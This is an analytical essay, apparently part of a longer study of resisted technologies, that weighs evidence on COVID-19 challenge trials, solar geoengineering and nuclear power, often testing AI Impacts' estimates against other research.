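An approved vaccine can't protect anyone until factories produce it. Pfizer made about 50 million doses in 2020 and Moderna about 20 million, together enough for 35 million people at two doses each. Governments were already paying companies to produce vaccines before approval, but money could not remove every obstacle. Bown (2023) describes how shortages of materials held back production under Operation Warp Speed and cross-border supply chains made the shortages worse.

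This limit matters less for a country that gets doses first. *Vaccines at Velocity* finds that Britain would have had enough doses even if vaccination had begun 90 days earlier, and that the United States would have run short only in the 90-day case. But its model assumes that the first country to approve a vaccine gets nearly all of the doses, which is reasonable for a single country but can't be true for every country at once.

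Heninger's multiplication by four and six is the weakest step in his estimate of the benefits, because it implies that an earlier approval would have moved vaccination forward everywhere. In 2021, much of the world was waiting for doses. Companies might have expanded their factories sooner if they had expected approval sooner. But in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) conclude that drug companies are unlikely to have enough incentive to build capacity as large, or as quickly, as society needs. Governments would probably have had to pay for the earlier expansion too.

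A small number of early doses could still have prevented many deaths. Więcek cites a calculation by the economist Alex Tabarrok that starting vaccination five weeks earlier would have prevented 14,000 deaths in American care homes alone, and care home residents needed only a small part of the supply.

### Other estimates

One estimate allows for a longer head start than Heninger's bolder plan. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, an essay on the ethics of the method, cites an unnamed study which found that challenge trials could have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The second number is exactly eight times the first, so the study evidently counted the same number of years saved for each month. If each person saved would have lived another ten years, 720,000 years of life is 72,000 deaths a month. If that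 figure is global, it is close to AI Impacts' lower estimate. A challenge trial could not credibly have brought licensing forward by eight months, because that would have required a licensed vaccine by about April 2020.

The Actuary Magazine's *Human Challenge Studies* says a four-month head start would surely have saved at least 200,000 to 300,000 lives. In its scenario, vaccination starts in August 2020 and reaches 20% of Americans, about 66 million people, before Thanksgiving. Even one dose each would have required almost all the vaccine that Pfizer and Moderna produced in 2020.

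Simulations give more modest results. In *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) compared a challenge trial with three kinds of field trial, all starting on 1 August 2020. The field trials had 30,000 participants. The best of them was an adaptive trial, in which researchers analysed the data every 30 days and stopped as soon as the result was clear. The challenge trial had 250 volunteers aged 18 to 25, four fifths of whom received the vaccine, and researchers followed them for 14 days after infection. The team simulated 756 combinations of assumptions about the vaccine, the epidemic and the trial.

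The outcome depended mostly on how long the challenge trial took to set up. The table shows the results for a vaccine with 50% efficacy, ten million doses a day, and a population that became more careful as deaths rose.

| Trial | Expected US deaths prevented, compared with having no vaccine |
|---|---|
| Adaptive field trial | 25,900 |
| Challenge trial, 30 days to set up | 34,400 |
| Challenge trial, 60 days to set up | 24,600 |
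| Challenge trial, 90 days to set up | 17,600 |
| Challenge trial, 120 days to set up | 12,800 |

With 30 days of preparation, the challenge trial led to approval a month sooner and prevented about 8,000 more deaths than the adaptive trial. With 60 days, it had no advantage. Longer preparation was worthwhile only if the virus was spreading slowly, and then there were few deaths to prevent. In one such case, a challenge trial with 90 days of preparation was still a month faster but prevented only about 500 more deaths.

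Berry and colleagues were too pessimistic about field trials. They expected an adaptive field trial to lead to approval between April and June 2021, but the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020. Challenge trials also took eight months or more to prepare, and with that figure the field trial would have had an even larger advantage in their model.

*Vaccines at Velocity* instead looks back, using a model that reproduces the actual course of deaths in Britain and the United States. The model divides the population by age and tracks infection, vaccination and fading immunity. The paper then simulates starting vaccination 30, 60 or 90 days earlier. By 1 July 2021, a 30-day head start would have prevented about 53,000 deaths in the United States and 10,000 in Britain, and a 90-day head start 130,000 and 48,000.

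For two months, this suggests an American figure near AI Impacts' first method and well above its second. But if the count continues to 1 January 2022, the American range falls to 45,000 to 65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lose their protection earlier and are more exposed to the next winter's wave. In some runs of the model, earlier vaccination led to more deaths. The results are also sensitive to how long protection lasts, which nobody knows exactly.

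The paper also considers whether it would be worth paying for an innovation that would probably not speed up a trial. In its example, the innovation costs $100 million and has a 6% chance of saving 30 days, a 3% chance of saving 60 and a 1% chance of saving 90, and the vaccines have a one-in-three chance of working. The expected benefit is 3,300 lives. The paper gives the cost as about $300 per life, but $100 million divided by 3,300 is about $30,000, which is still very cheap for saving a life.

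The most ambitious study, by researchers at Imperial College London, modelled faster vaccination in general rather than challenge trials. They estimated that countries would have saved more than eight million lives, 4.8 million of them in lower- and middle-income countries, if they had developed and begun delivering vaccines within 100 days, according to van Elsland, in *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*. With more investment in factories and health systems, the estimate rises to 11 million. A challenge trial with a manufactured virus could not have met the 100-day deadline, because preparing such a trial for a new virus takes more than twice that long.

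All of these figures depend on how many deaths vaccines prevented, which researchers disagree about. One early model gave up to 20 million in the first year, or about 1.7 million a month. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports an estimate for 141 countries, equal to 300,000 a month. A later study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford found that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths between the start of vaccination and October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million, according to HealthDay's *Study estimates COVID-19 vaccinations prevented more than 2.5 million deaths* (2025). That is about 54,000 a month, though the average includes later years, when most people already had some immunity. On these figures, gaining two months could have saved between about 100,000 and more than three million lives.

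### Trials that could have been faster

The simplest way around the safety rule was to start a large safety trial before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The March 2020 proposal for challenge trials had included a separate safety study, and Więcek points out that such a study works just as well with an ordinary efficacy trial. According to *Vaccines at Velocity*, if companies had begun large safety trials when Phase 2 started, they could have had two months of data by late August, about three months before they applied for authorisation. If there had also been evidence of efficacy, the FDA might have approved a vaccine in September.

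That evidence could have come from volunteers exposed to infected people, or from larger field trials that started earlier. Larger, earlier field trials raise no new ethical problem, but they are expensive, and companies would have had to risk the money on vaccines that might fail. Companies would also have had to do much of the slow work sooner. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* describes that work: making doses to the required standard, filing paperwork, negotiating insurance, guessing which countries will have the most infections, and recruiting tens of thousands of people. Więcek thinks governments should have paid for all the trials, because in 2020 a dose of vaccine was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much to society as its price.

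The time saved also depends on when safety testing starts. Berry and colleagues proposed starting a 5,000-person safety study only after a successful challenge trial. In their model this added no delay, because the study took 106 days and the FDA's ordinary licensing process took 120. But emergency authorisation actually took three or four weeks, so waiting for the safety study would have delayed the vaccine. Steuwer (2024) argues in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* that faster safety testing after a challenge trial is ethically no more problematic than the usual procedure, but this approach would have helped in 2020 only if the challenge trial had finished early.

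Challenge trials could also have worked alongside field trials. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using them for an early indication of efficacy, so that companies could move money and factories to the better vaccines before Phase 3 ended. In *Pandemic vaccine testing*, Gerhard, Strom and Eyal (2022) describe five ways to combine the two designs, including pooling data from both to answer a single question. They had mainly later vaccines in mind, and questions that the first trials had left open, such as the best doses and intervals.

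Britain extended the gap between vaccine doses from 3 weeks to 12, and one model found that this prevented about 10,000 deaths by September 2021. Więcek would have added another 10,000 people to the Phase 3 trials to test smaller doses or longer gaps from the start. Manufacturers had little incentive to find out whether half a dose worked nearly as well, but if it had, the same factories could have protected twice as many people.

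### A realistic range

A conventional challenge trial that began preparing in March 2020 would not have sped up the first vaccines. A more extreme plan could have saved up to three months, but it would have needed volunteers exposed to infected people, a large safety trial that began in about May, and a regulator willing to accept the results. Nobody has shown that this plan would have worked, and about half of it has nothing to do with challenge trials.

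At the rate given by Lee and colleagues, three months of the pandemic meant 900,000 deaths and $1.5 trillion in lost output worldwide. These figures are an upper limit on the savings, because they assume that vaccines would have ended the pandemic as soon as they were approved. Doses were scarce at first and did not prevent every death, so a very good outcome would have saved a few hundred thousand lives and some hundreds of billions of dollars, and the most likely saving was close to zero.

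Challenge trials looked more valuable in the spring of 2020 than they do now. Steuwer observes that field trials were much faster than advocates of challenge trials had feared, and that much of the expected value of challenge trials came from a small chance of a very large gain. If the virus had become rare, or if the first vaccines had failed, a prepared challenge trial might have saved many months. Berry and colleagues recommended preparing one as insurance against such outcomes.

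A company could have kept only a small part of any gain. The 70 million doses that Pfizer and Moderna made in 2020 were enough for 35 million courses, worth $1.4 billion at the highest price of $40 a course. At the profit margins of 25% to 60% that AI Impacts reports, the two companies together would have made $350 million to $840 million. They sold those doses later anyway. To earn billions more, as Heninger suggests they could have, one company would probably have had to get ahead of its rivals and take some of their orders. Pfizer and Moderna were also likely to finish their ordinary trials first, so they had very little to gain from a challenge trial to justify the risk that a volunteer would die.

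## Solar geoengineering: research held back before use

Researchers had run challenge trials for decades before COVID-19. Solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, met resistance at a much earlier stage, before anyone had properly tested it outdoors. The form scientists have studied most is stratospheric aerosol injection.

### How it would work

Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide about 20 km up into the stratosphere, where the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. Winds would spread the droplets around the world, and the droplets would reflect a small part of incoming sunlight. Rain washes sulphur out of the lower atmosphere within days, but it doesn't rain in the stratosphere, so droplets there can last for a year or more. The same cooling takes about 50 times less sulphur there than in the lower atmosphere, according to Skeptical Science's *Revisiting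 the Geoengineering Question*. Researchers are also considering solid particles such as chalk, which might do less damage to the ozone layer.

The best evidence that solar geoengineering would work comes from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about 0.5°C for nearly two years. *Safeguarding the polar regions from dangerous geoengineering* (Siegert, Sevestre and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that offsetting much of today's warming would take hundreds of thousands to millions of tonnes of material a year. One estimate is that this would require 60,000 flights a year, or 0.15% of the world's current total. Specially built or modified aircraft would be the most efficient. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) reports that some researchers expect the infrastructure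 to take two decades to develop, while others think existing aircraft could start sooner at lower altitudes.

The cooling would last only as long as the flights continued. Aerosols do not remove carbon dioxide, so if the flights stopped suddenly, the warming that the aerosols had offset would return, which researchers call termination shock. Most of that warming would return within one to five years, according to *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by a former supporter of research. If the aerosols had offset 1°C of warming, people would have a few years to adapt to a change that greenhouse gases took more than a century to cause.

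Supporters see the droplets' short life as an advantage because a government that disliked the results could stop. This is true for the first few years, but stopping after decades of use, with emissions still rising, would be extremely dangerous.

### Who would gain

AI Impacts compares the direct cost of $1–10 billion a year with $1–10 trillion a year in avoided climate damage by mid-century. Poulin reports lower costs, from $500 million per decade to $2.5 billion a year. The lower figure is not credible because it would leave about $830 for each of 60,000 flights a year. Side effects would probably cost more than the flights. AI Impacts allows up to about $100 billion a year for reduced solar power output and possibly poorer harvests. Even so, the benefits would be at least nine times the costs if aerosols prevented most of the damage and caused no serious new harm. Opponents dispute both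 assumptions.

A broad group of countries would receive most of the trillions of dollars in benefits from solar geoengineering and could share the costs. They could also agree on how much to cool the planet, which would reduce the risk of conflict. But they would first have to negotiate a controversial agreement, and the existing treaties were all written for other purposes.

A large country could act without such an agreement. AI Impacts estimates that it would gain about $10 billion a year on net, based on what large countries now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. This estimate may be far too low for later decades. A country with a fifth of the world's economy and a fifth of the damage would avoid losses of $200 billion to $2 trillion a year by mid-century. The incentive has been much smaller so far, but it is likely to grow.

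For coastal cities, levees are cheaper than aerosol injection. The largest private oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year, and some have spent a few billion a year on green investments, so they could perhaps afford aerosol injection. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports a former Trump adviser's argument that it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. But a company that paid for it would take the blame and share the benefit with the whole industry. Small actors also seem unlikely to succeed alone. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players probably could not take control of the climate.

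### The taboo on publishing

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed solar geoengineering in 1974, but few scientists took it up. AI Impacts counts only one or two papers on geoengineering a year before 2006. No law or journal prohibited such papers. According to Hamilton (2013), almost all climate scientists disapproved of the research, and even of discussing it in public. They feared that governments would use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse not to cut emissions.

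In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo on such research. He called for serious research into aerosol injection in the journal *Climatic Change* because efforts to cut emissions had been "grossly unsuccessful". Fellow scientists criticised him heavily, but by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year on the subject. *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, by Lawrence and Crutzen, also dates the change to the mid-2000s, particularly to the journal issue in which his paper appeared.

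Colleagues enforced the taboo through disapproval, which could do little harm to a Nobel laureate. Once he had made the subject respectable, other scientists could study it with computer models, which required no test site or permit. Outdoor experiments required both, so opponents had more chances to stop them.

### Two cancelled experiments

The first of the two aerosol experiments that AI Impacts counts was part of a British project called SPICE. In 2011 its engineers planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a tethered balloon, to test equipment that might one day release particles from much higher up. The environmental organisation ETC Group campaigned against the test, and more than 50 groups signed an open letter asking the British government to cancel it. The project's funders postponed the test, and the researchers called it off in May 2012. Opposition was only part of the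 explanation, since the researchers cited the lack of rules for such research and concern about a patent application by people connected with the project.

Opponents had a clearer effect on the second experiment, SCoPEx. Harvard professors began it in 2015, mostly with money from foundations and philanthropists. They wanted to release chalk particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles spread and reflected light. In 2021 they planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the balloon's equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

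A third cancellation involved a different method, marine cloud brightening, in which researchers spray salt water into the air to make low clouds more reflective. In 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city council learned of the experiment from The New York Times and voted unanimously to stop it. Opposition is evidently not automatic, since Australian researchers have been testing the same method over the Great Barrier Reef since 2016, mainly with government money. They had their government's support and were trying to save a reef that Australians value, whereas the people of Alameda had not been told about the experiment or offered any benefit from it.

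### Safety that nobody can prove

AI Impacts explains large countries' restraint mainly by the lack of outdoor experiments, which it attributes largely to climate scientists. It says that most of them oppose geoengineering and that some write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Those reports do not recommend experiments, so governments rarely fund any. When researchers do propose one, opponents point to the unknown risks, which remain unknown because the experiment does not happen.

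How much an experiment could do to break this loop depends on what it can measure. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, explain that climate models only approximate how individual particles form and grow. Particle size affects where the particles travel and how much light they reflect, so small errors in the approximations become large differences between the models' forecasts. Volcanoes are an imperfect guide because their plumes are much bigger. Releasing a few hundred grams of material from a balloon, or watching a small plume spread, could help correct the models.

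Small experiments cannot show what years of worldwide use would do to the Indian monsoon, so researchers would have to estimate the effects from improved models. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann made this objection to British plans for outdoor trials in a 2025 letter to The Guardian. They argued that nobody had shown the trials could answer the most important questions, and that even small trials might develop technology that others could use on a large scale. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that their objection overlooks the trials' narrower purpose of improving the models. They are right about the purpose, but a government deciding whether to cool the planet would still have to rely mostly on simulations.

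AI Impacts therefore probably exaggerates how much the missing experiments matter. Even after a dozen successful balloon flights, a large country would still be unsure how solar geoengineering would affect rainfall and how its neighbours would react. The flights wouldn't satisfy most opponents either. SPICE would have released only water, and the Swedish flight nothing at all, so the danger of the tests cannot have been the main objection. The Indigenous Environmental Network celebrated when SCoPEx ended, and linked solar geoengineering to "racism, colonialism, and white supremacy". Hulme, in *The False Promises of Polar Geoengineering (Research)*, argues that more research cannot resolve the cultural, ethical and political difficulties of deciding whether to use it.

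Some critics would accept experiments later. Breakthrough Energy's *Geoengineering quantified* quotes Govindasamy Bala of the Indian Institute of Science, who wants scientists to compare the risks of geoengineering with those of warming before anyone tests or uses it. Scientists can begin that comparison with models and observations of volcanoes, so postponing outdoor experiments slows learning but does not stop it.

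### The case against

Termination shock is the most frightening risk because nobody can guarantee that it won't happen. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so unless people removed it, the flights might have to continue for longer than most states have existed, through wars, depressions and changes of government. A country could keep spare aircraft, and others could take over if it stopped, but only if they were still able and willing. The Breakthrough Journal essay adds that no clear threshold defines a climate emergency, so politicians might start the flights in a panic, with no plan for ending them.

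The effects would also be uneven. Dimming the sun evenly would cool the tropics too much and the poles too little. In models that combine rising carbon dioxide with enough aerosol to hold temperatures steady, average rainfall decreases. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that the models disagree on whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions. However, a review that O'Loughlin and Visioni quote found that nearly all regions would have a climate closer to the historical one than they would with unchecked warming. Still, if a country suffered a drought after its neighbour began spraying, it would be hard to prove that the aerosols were not to blame, and this could lead to conflict even if they were harmless.

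The original taboo arose from the fear that people would cut emissions less if they expected to be able to cool the planet cheaply. AI Impacts replies that governments do not respond rationally to climate change even now, so nobody can predict how they would react. But if their reaction is unpredictable, the fear could still prove justified, and the Republican pitch about a lifeline for fossil fuels is what opponents had warned of. Aerosols also would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

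No international body has the authority to decide how much cooling there should be or who should compensate those harmed by it. The 1977 convention on environmental modification covers only hostile uses. A 2013 decision under the London Protocol, a treaty on marine pollution, concerns geoengineering at sea and had not entered into force when C2G2's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* described it. Lazard reports that countries have proposed two resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. AI Impacts doubts that this legal uncertainty explains why nobody has used the technology, because large countries often pursue their own interests where the law is unclear. That tendency is also a reason to take the opponents' worry more seriously. The Carnegie Endowment warns in a study that geoengineering could damage international security and delay emission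 cuts long enough to cause irreversible changes.

These arguments make the test of motive harder to apply. A large country that held back to spare others a drought would be resisting a temptation in AI Impacts' sense, but one that held back for fear of retaliation or a change in its own rainfall would be acting in its own interest. Governments have said too little in public to show how much each reason matters.

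The most prominent scientific case against the technology is a 2025 assessment in *Frontiers in Science*. Siegert and 41 other experts examined five proposals for protecting the polar regions, including aerosol injection, and judged each on effectiveness, feasibility, side effects, cost and governance. They concluded that none was workable in the coming decades and that all would be environmentally dangerous. They also advised against further research, which they considered a poor use of limited time and money. In a policy brief, Siegert and colleagues note that many of them have been lead authors of IPCC reports, which supports AI Impacts' account of where the opposition has influence.

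In a commentary on *Safeguarding the polar regions from dangerous geoengineering*, Henry and Duffey (2025), who specialize in aerosol injection, point out two errors. The assessment called aerosols ineffective in the dark polar winter, but in models the Arctic cools most in winter, probably because the ocean has absorbed less heat over the summer. It also implied that aircraft would have to release aerosols near the poles, but in every model the poles cool even when the release is at the equator. Henry and Duffey also object that the assessment has a section on harms but none on benefits, such as preserving sea ice. As specialists, they have an interest in further research, but the model results support them on both errors.

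More than 120 scientists signed another reply calling for more research (Kaufman 2025, *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*). The errors weaken the assessment's advice to stop research, which would make sense only if scientists already knew enough to rule the technology out. They do not affect the arguments about termination, governance or emissions.

### Money, companies and bans

Governments and investors have not followed that advice. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) awarded £57 million to 26 research projects on solar geoengineering, which it will support from 2026 to 2029. They include a few small outdoor experiments, for essential questions that researchers cannot answer with models. Geoengineering Monitor, a website run by opponents, lists funding for 2025 that adds up to about €127 million. ARIA provided about half of it, and investors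 in a single company, Stardust Solutions, provided another two fifths.

Stardust, a US-Israeli start-up, is developing reflective particles and hopes to sell the technology to governments. It has raised $75 million (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). AI Impacts did not consider a company like this when it analysed who might gain. Such a company would only need to persuade one rich government to pay, without capturing the benefits of a cooler climate itself, and in the meantime it has a reason to lobby for the technology. Poulin could not establish whether Stardust had run or would run outdoor tests.

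A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide without waiting for anyone's approval. It launched the first in Mexico in 2022, and after more launches the following year the Mexican government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering. The company moved to Nevada and California, and was still launching balloons in February 2026. Its launches show how easily someone can ignore the norm against outdoor releases, but by 2025 it had released only about a tenth of a tonne of sulphur dioxide, far too little to affect the climate.

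American states have tried to go further than Mexico. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. In the legislative session before August 2026, politicians in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict geoengineering or weather modification, but only one became law. Many supporters of these bills confuse solar geoengineering with "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray the public with toxic chemicals. The bans are therefore poor evidence that societies can weigh a technology's real dangers and decline it. They also cannot stop another country from using geoengineering. Some states are reconsidering bans. Alaska, for example, is moving towards permits and close oversight instead, according to the Federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

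Opinion among policymakers and environmentalists is moving the other way. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who says American and European policymakers are privately considering the technology, and reports that some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Iceland on intervening in the climate. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling to end public funding of such research, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

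The restraint on research is failing. The taboo on publishing has gone, and a single project that compares climate models has produced 170 peer-reviewed papers. Opponents can still stop individual outdoor experiments, but a government agency and a well-funded company now want to run them. No country has yet used aerosol injection to cool the planet, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, because no country has had a suitable fleet of aircraft and most of the expected benefit is still decades away. Poulin reports that some scientists expect widespread use of solar geoengineering before the end of the century.

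## Nuclear power: refused in some countries and priced out in others

Governments that turned down nuclear power, unlike those considering solar geoengineering, gave up a technology they could already buy. Reactors split uranium atoms and use the heat to drive a steam turbine. They emit almost no carbon dioxide or air pollution while running. But an accident can release radioactive material, spent fuel stays dangerous for a very long time, and the same technology can help a country make nuclear weapons. France, Italy, Germany and the United States all knew these benefits and risks, but made different choices from one another.

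### Four countries, one technology

| Country | Decision | Who decided | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Build enough reactors to supply most of its electricity | The government, without a public or parliamentary debate | 1973 oil crisis |
| Italy | Give up nuclear power (1987) and not return to it (2011) | Voters, in two referendums | Chernobyl, then Fukushima |
| Germany | Close its plants by 2022 (decided in 2011) | Angela Merkel's government | Fukushima |
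| United States | No national decision, but utilities almost stopped starting plants after 1978 | Regulators, courts and utilities | Local protests from the early 1960s, a 1971 court ruling, the Three Mile Island accident (1979) |

France imported an American reactor design from Westinghouse, adapted it and then built three series of its own, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. The programme, known as the Messmer Plan, met large protests but continued.

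In Italy's 1987 referendum, 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions. A government elected in 2008 called the result a terrible mistake and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan a few months after the Fukushima accident.

Germany's anti-nuclear movement grew out of local opposition to a plant at Wyhl and helped create the Green Party. No new construction began after 1982. A coalition that included the Greens decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Merkel's government reversed that decision, then returned to a phase-out after the Fukushima accident. The accident served as a warning, and its political effects were far greater than the harm from radiation, which Japan has confirmed as the cause of only one death.

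American resistance also began locally. In 1964 a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, after protests. The protesters had a strong argument because the site was close to the San Andreas fault. AI Impacts traces national groups such as Friends of the Earth to protests like this one. Opponents never won a national ban, but only two American reactors begun since 1978 have been finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

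All four countries had protesters and saw the same accidents on television, but they differed in how easily opponents could influence the decision. The French government could proceed without anyone else's approval, while Italian opponents could force a vote and American opponents could go to court. Timing also mattered, because by 1989 France got 75% of its electricity from reactors, and giving them up would have been far harder than closing Italy's four plants.

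Nuclear power fits the definition of a resisted temptation less well than challenge trials do, because the definition concerns harm to others and an Italian who voted against reactors was partly protecting her own family. A utility that wanted to build reactors but gave up because of other people's fears fits the definition better.

### What refusal cost

Germany provides the best estimate because its plants already existed, so nobody had to guess what they would cost to build. AI Impacts cites the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who studied the closure of about half of them. Each year, running other power stations instead cost $1.6 billion, the extra carbon dioxide did $1.8 billion of damage, and air pollution killed 1,100 more people. Germany gained $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. The net loss was $3.2 billion a year, not counting the deaths.

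The Italian figure is much weaker. It comes from the government elected in 2008, which wanted to build reactors and said that leaving nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this to €1.8 billion a year, but spread over the 21 years from the referendum to 2008, it would be €2.4 billion a year.

For the United States, AI Impacts imagines that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, comes from new reactors instead of coal or gas. By one estimate, nuclear power would cost $30 per megawatt-hour under better rules, compared with $50 for coal. AI Impacts' own estimate starts from an American price of $150. Construction accounts for about 80% of that, or $120, and South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. At Korean prices, construction would cost $30 and everything else $30, for a total of $60. Coal costs $70–160 and gas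 $40–70. AI Impacts therefore assumes that nuclear power could be $20 cheaper than coal and about the same price as gas.

| Effect of 800 TWh a year of new nuclear power | If it replaced coal | If it replaced gas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct saving | $16 billion | Close to zero |
| Climate damage avoided, at $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide | About $30 billion | About $20 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution avoided | About 20,000 | About 2,000 |

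The $1–10 billion a year in AI Impacts' summary therefore fits Germany and Italy better than the United States. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, largely because gas replaced it, so the gas column is now more realistic for much of the new capacity. A utility would also receive only the direct saving, not the public benefit of cleaner air, so it would gain almost nothing by building a reactor instead of a gas plant.

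Estimates of the deaths and emissions that more nuclear power would have prevented worldwide depend heavily on how fast the industry is assumed to have grown. Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone* (2017) estimates that the world would have avoided about 4.2 million deaths and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2015 if it had kept adding reactors at the rate of the mid-1980s, and 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes if construction had kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976. The
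 second scenario implies that reactors would have supplied two thirds of the world's electricity in 2015, and Lang accepts that replacing so much coal and gas was unlikely. The Tony Blair Institute estimates a much lower 28.9 billion tonnes since 1991, according to World Nuclear News' *Expansion of nuclear needs change in risk perception, report says*.

### The regulatory ratchet

AI Impacts attributes the decline of American nuclear power to a regulatory ratchet, in which each new safety rule makes plants slower and more expensive to build. Utilities then order fewer plants, so builders get less practice and costs rise again.

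Suppose each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost by 20%. The eighth plant, after three doublings, would cost 51% as much as the first. Now suppose a rule adds 20% to the cost of every plant, and utilities respond by building only two. The second plant costs 80% × 1.2, or 96%, of the first plant's original price. That is 88% more than the eighth plant would have cost without the rule, although the rule itself added only 20%.

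Rules are also easier to add than to remove. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975, would take much of the blame for a meltdown but none for deaths from coal smoke. Ethics boards face the same asymmetry. AI Impacts cannot tell whether such incentives explain the NRC's behaviour or whether activists deliberately used regulation to stop construction.

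The Breakthrough Institute, which wants looser rules, agrees that regulation drove up costs but finds that they rose in two sudden jumps rather than steadily. In 1971 a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that a new environmental law applied to reactor licences. Licensing stopped for two years while officials rewrote their rules, and reactors completed afterwards cost about 25% more. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped licensing again and introduced hundreds of requirements, some of which applied to reactors already under construction. The median cost of those reactors was 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

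Lost practice, the other half of the ratchet, does not explain why costs rose during the boom years, when American builders were getting plenty of practice. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

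Lost practice better explains the high cost of recent projects. At Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which began after a gap of decades, workers placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest that gaps in skills and training were partly responsible.

### Whether rules raised costs tenfold

AI Impacts says that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. It mainly blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. Lang's study reaches a similar number by a different method.

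Lang uses cost data from seven countries, covering 58% of all power reactors ever built. He estimates the learning rate, which is the percentage by which costs fall each time the total capacity of reactors started worldwide doubles. Until about 1967 the American rate was 23%. It then became −94%, meaning that costs nearly doubled each time capacity doubled. If the early rate had continued, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015, less than a tenth of the actual cost of about $4,000.

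Only part of that tenfold gap is an actual rise in cost. World capacity doubled almost four times between 1967 and 2015, so at Lang's early rate costs would have fallen by another 64%. His curve therefore implies a cost of about $980 in 1967, and the actual cost in 2015 was roughly four times that. The rest of the gap is improvement that he assumes would have happened. It was possible, since Lang notes that American air travel had a learning rate of 27% for half a century, but nobody can know. His paper does not examine the causes, although he thinks fear about safety was probably behind many of them.

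Lang reports that American coal plants, which had different safety rules, nearly doubled in cost while nuclear plants became about seven times as expensive. Nuclear costs therefore rose partly because of higher wages, material prices and environmental standards, not only because of safety rules.

Poor management explains more. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compare two official cost models for the same kind of reactor entering service in 1987. In these models, a well-run project cost $1.46 billion and took six years, while a typical project cost $2.53 billion and took more than eight. Both had the same regulator, so much of the difference must come from how well people ran the work. In an illustrative calculation, Forsyth and colleagues assign 43% of the cost of redoing work to designers and managers, 36%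 to the regulator and 21% to construction firms. These shares depend on assumptions about how competent each party was.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. Regulation's total share is probably higher, because safety goals also influenced the design changes they count separately. But workers also lost time when they lacked tools and materials or when crews got in each other's way. The containment building is a small part of a plant's total cost, so these findings may not hold for the rest of the plant.

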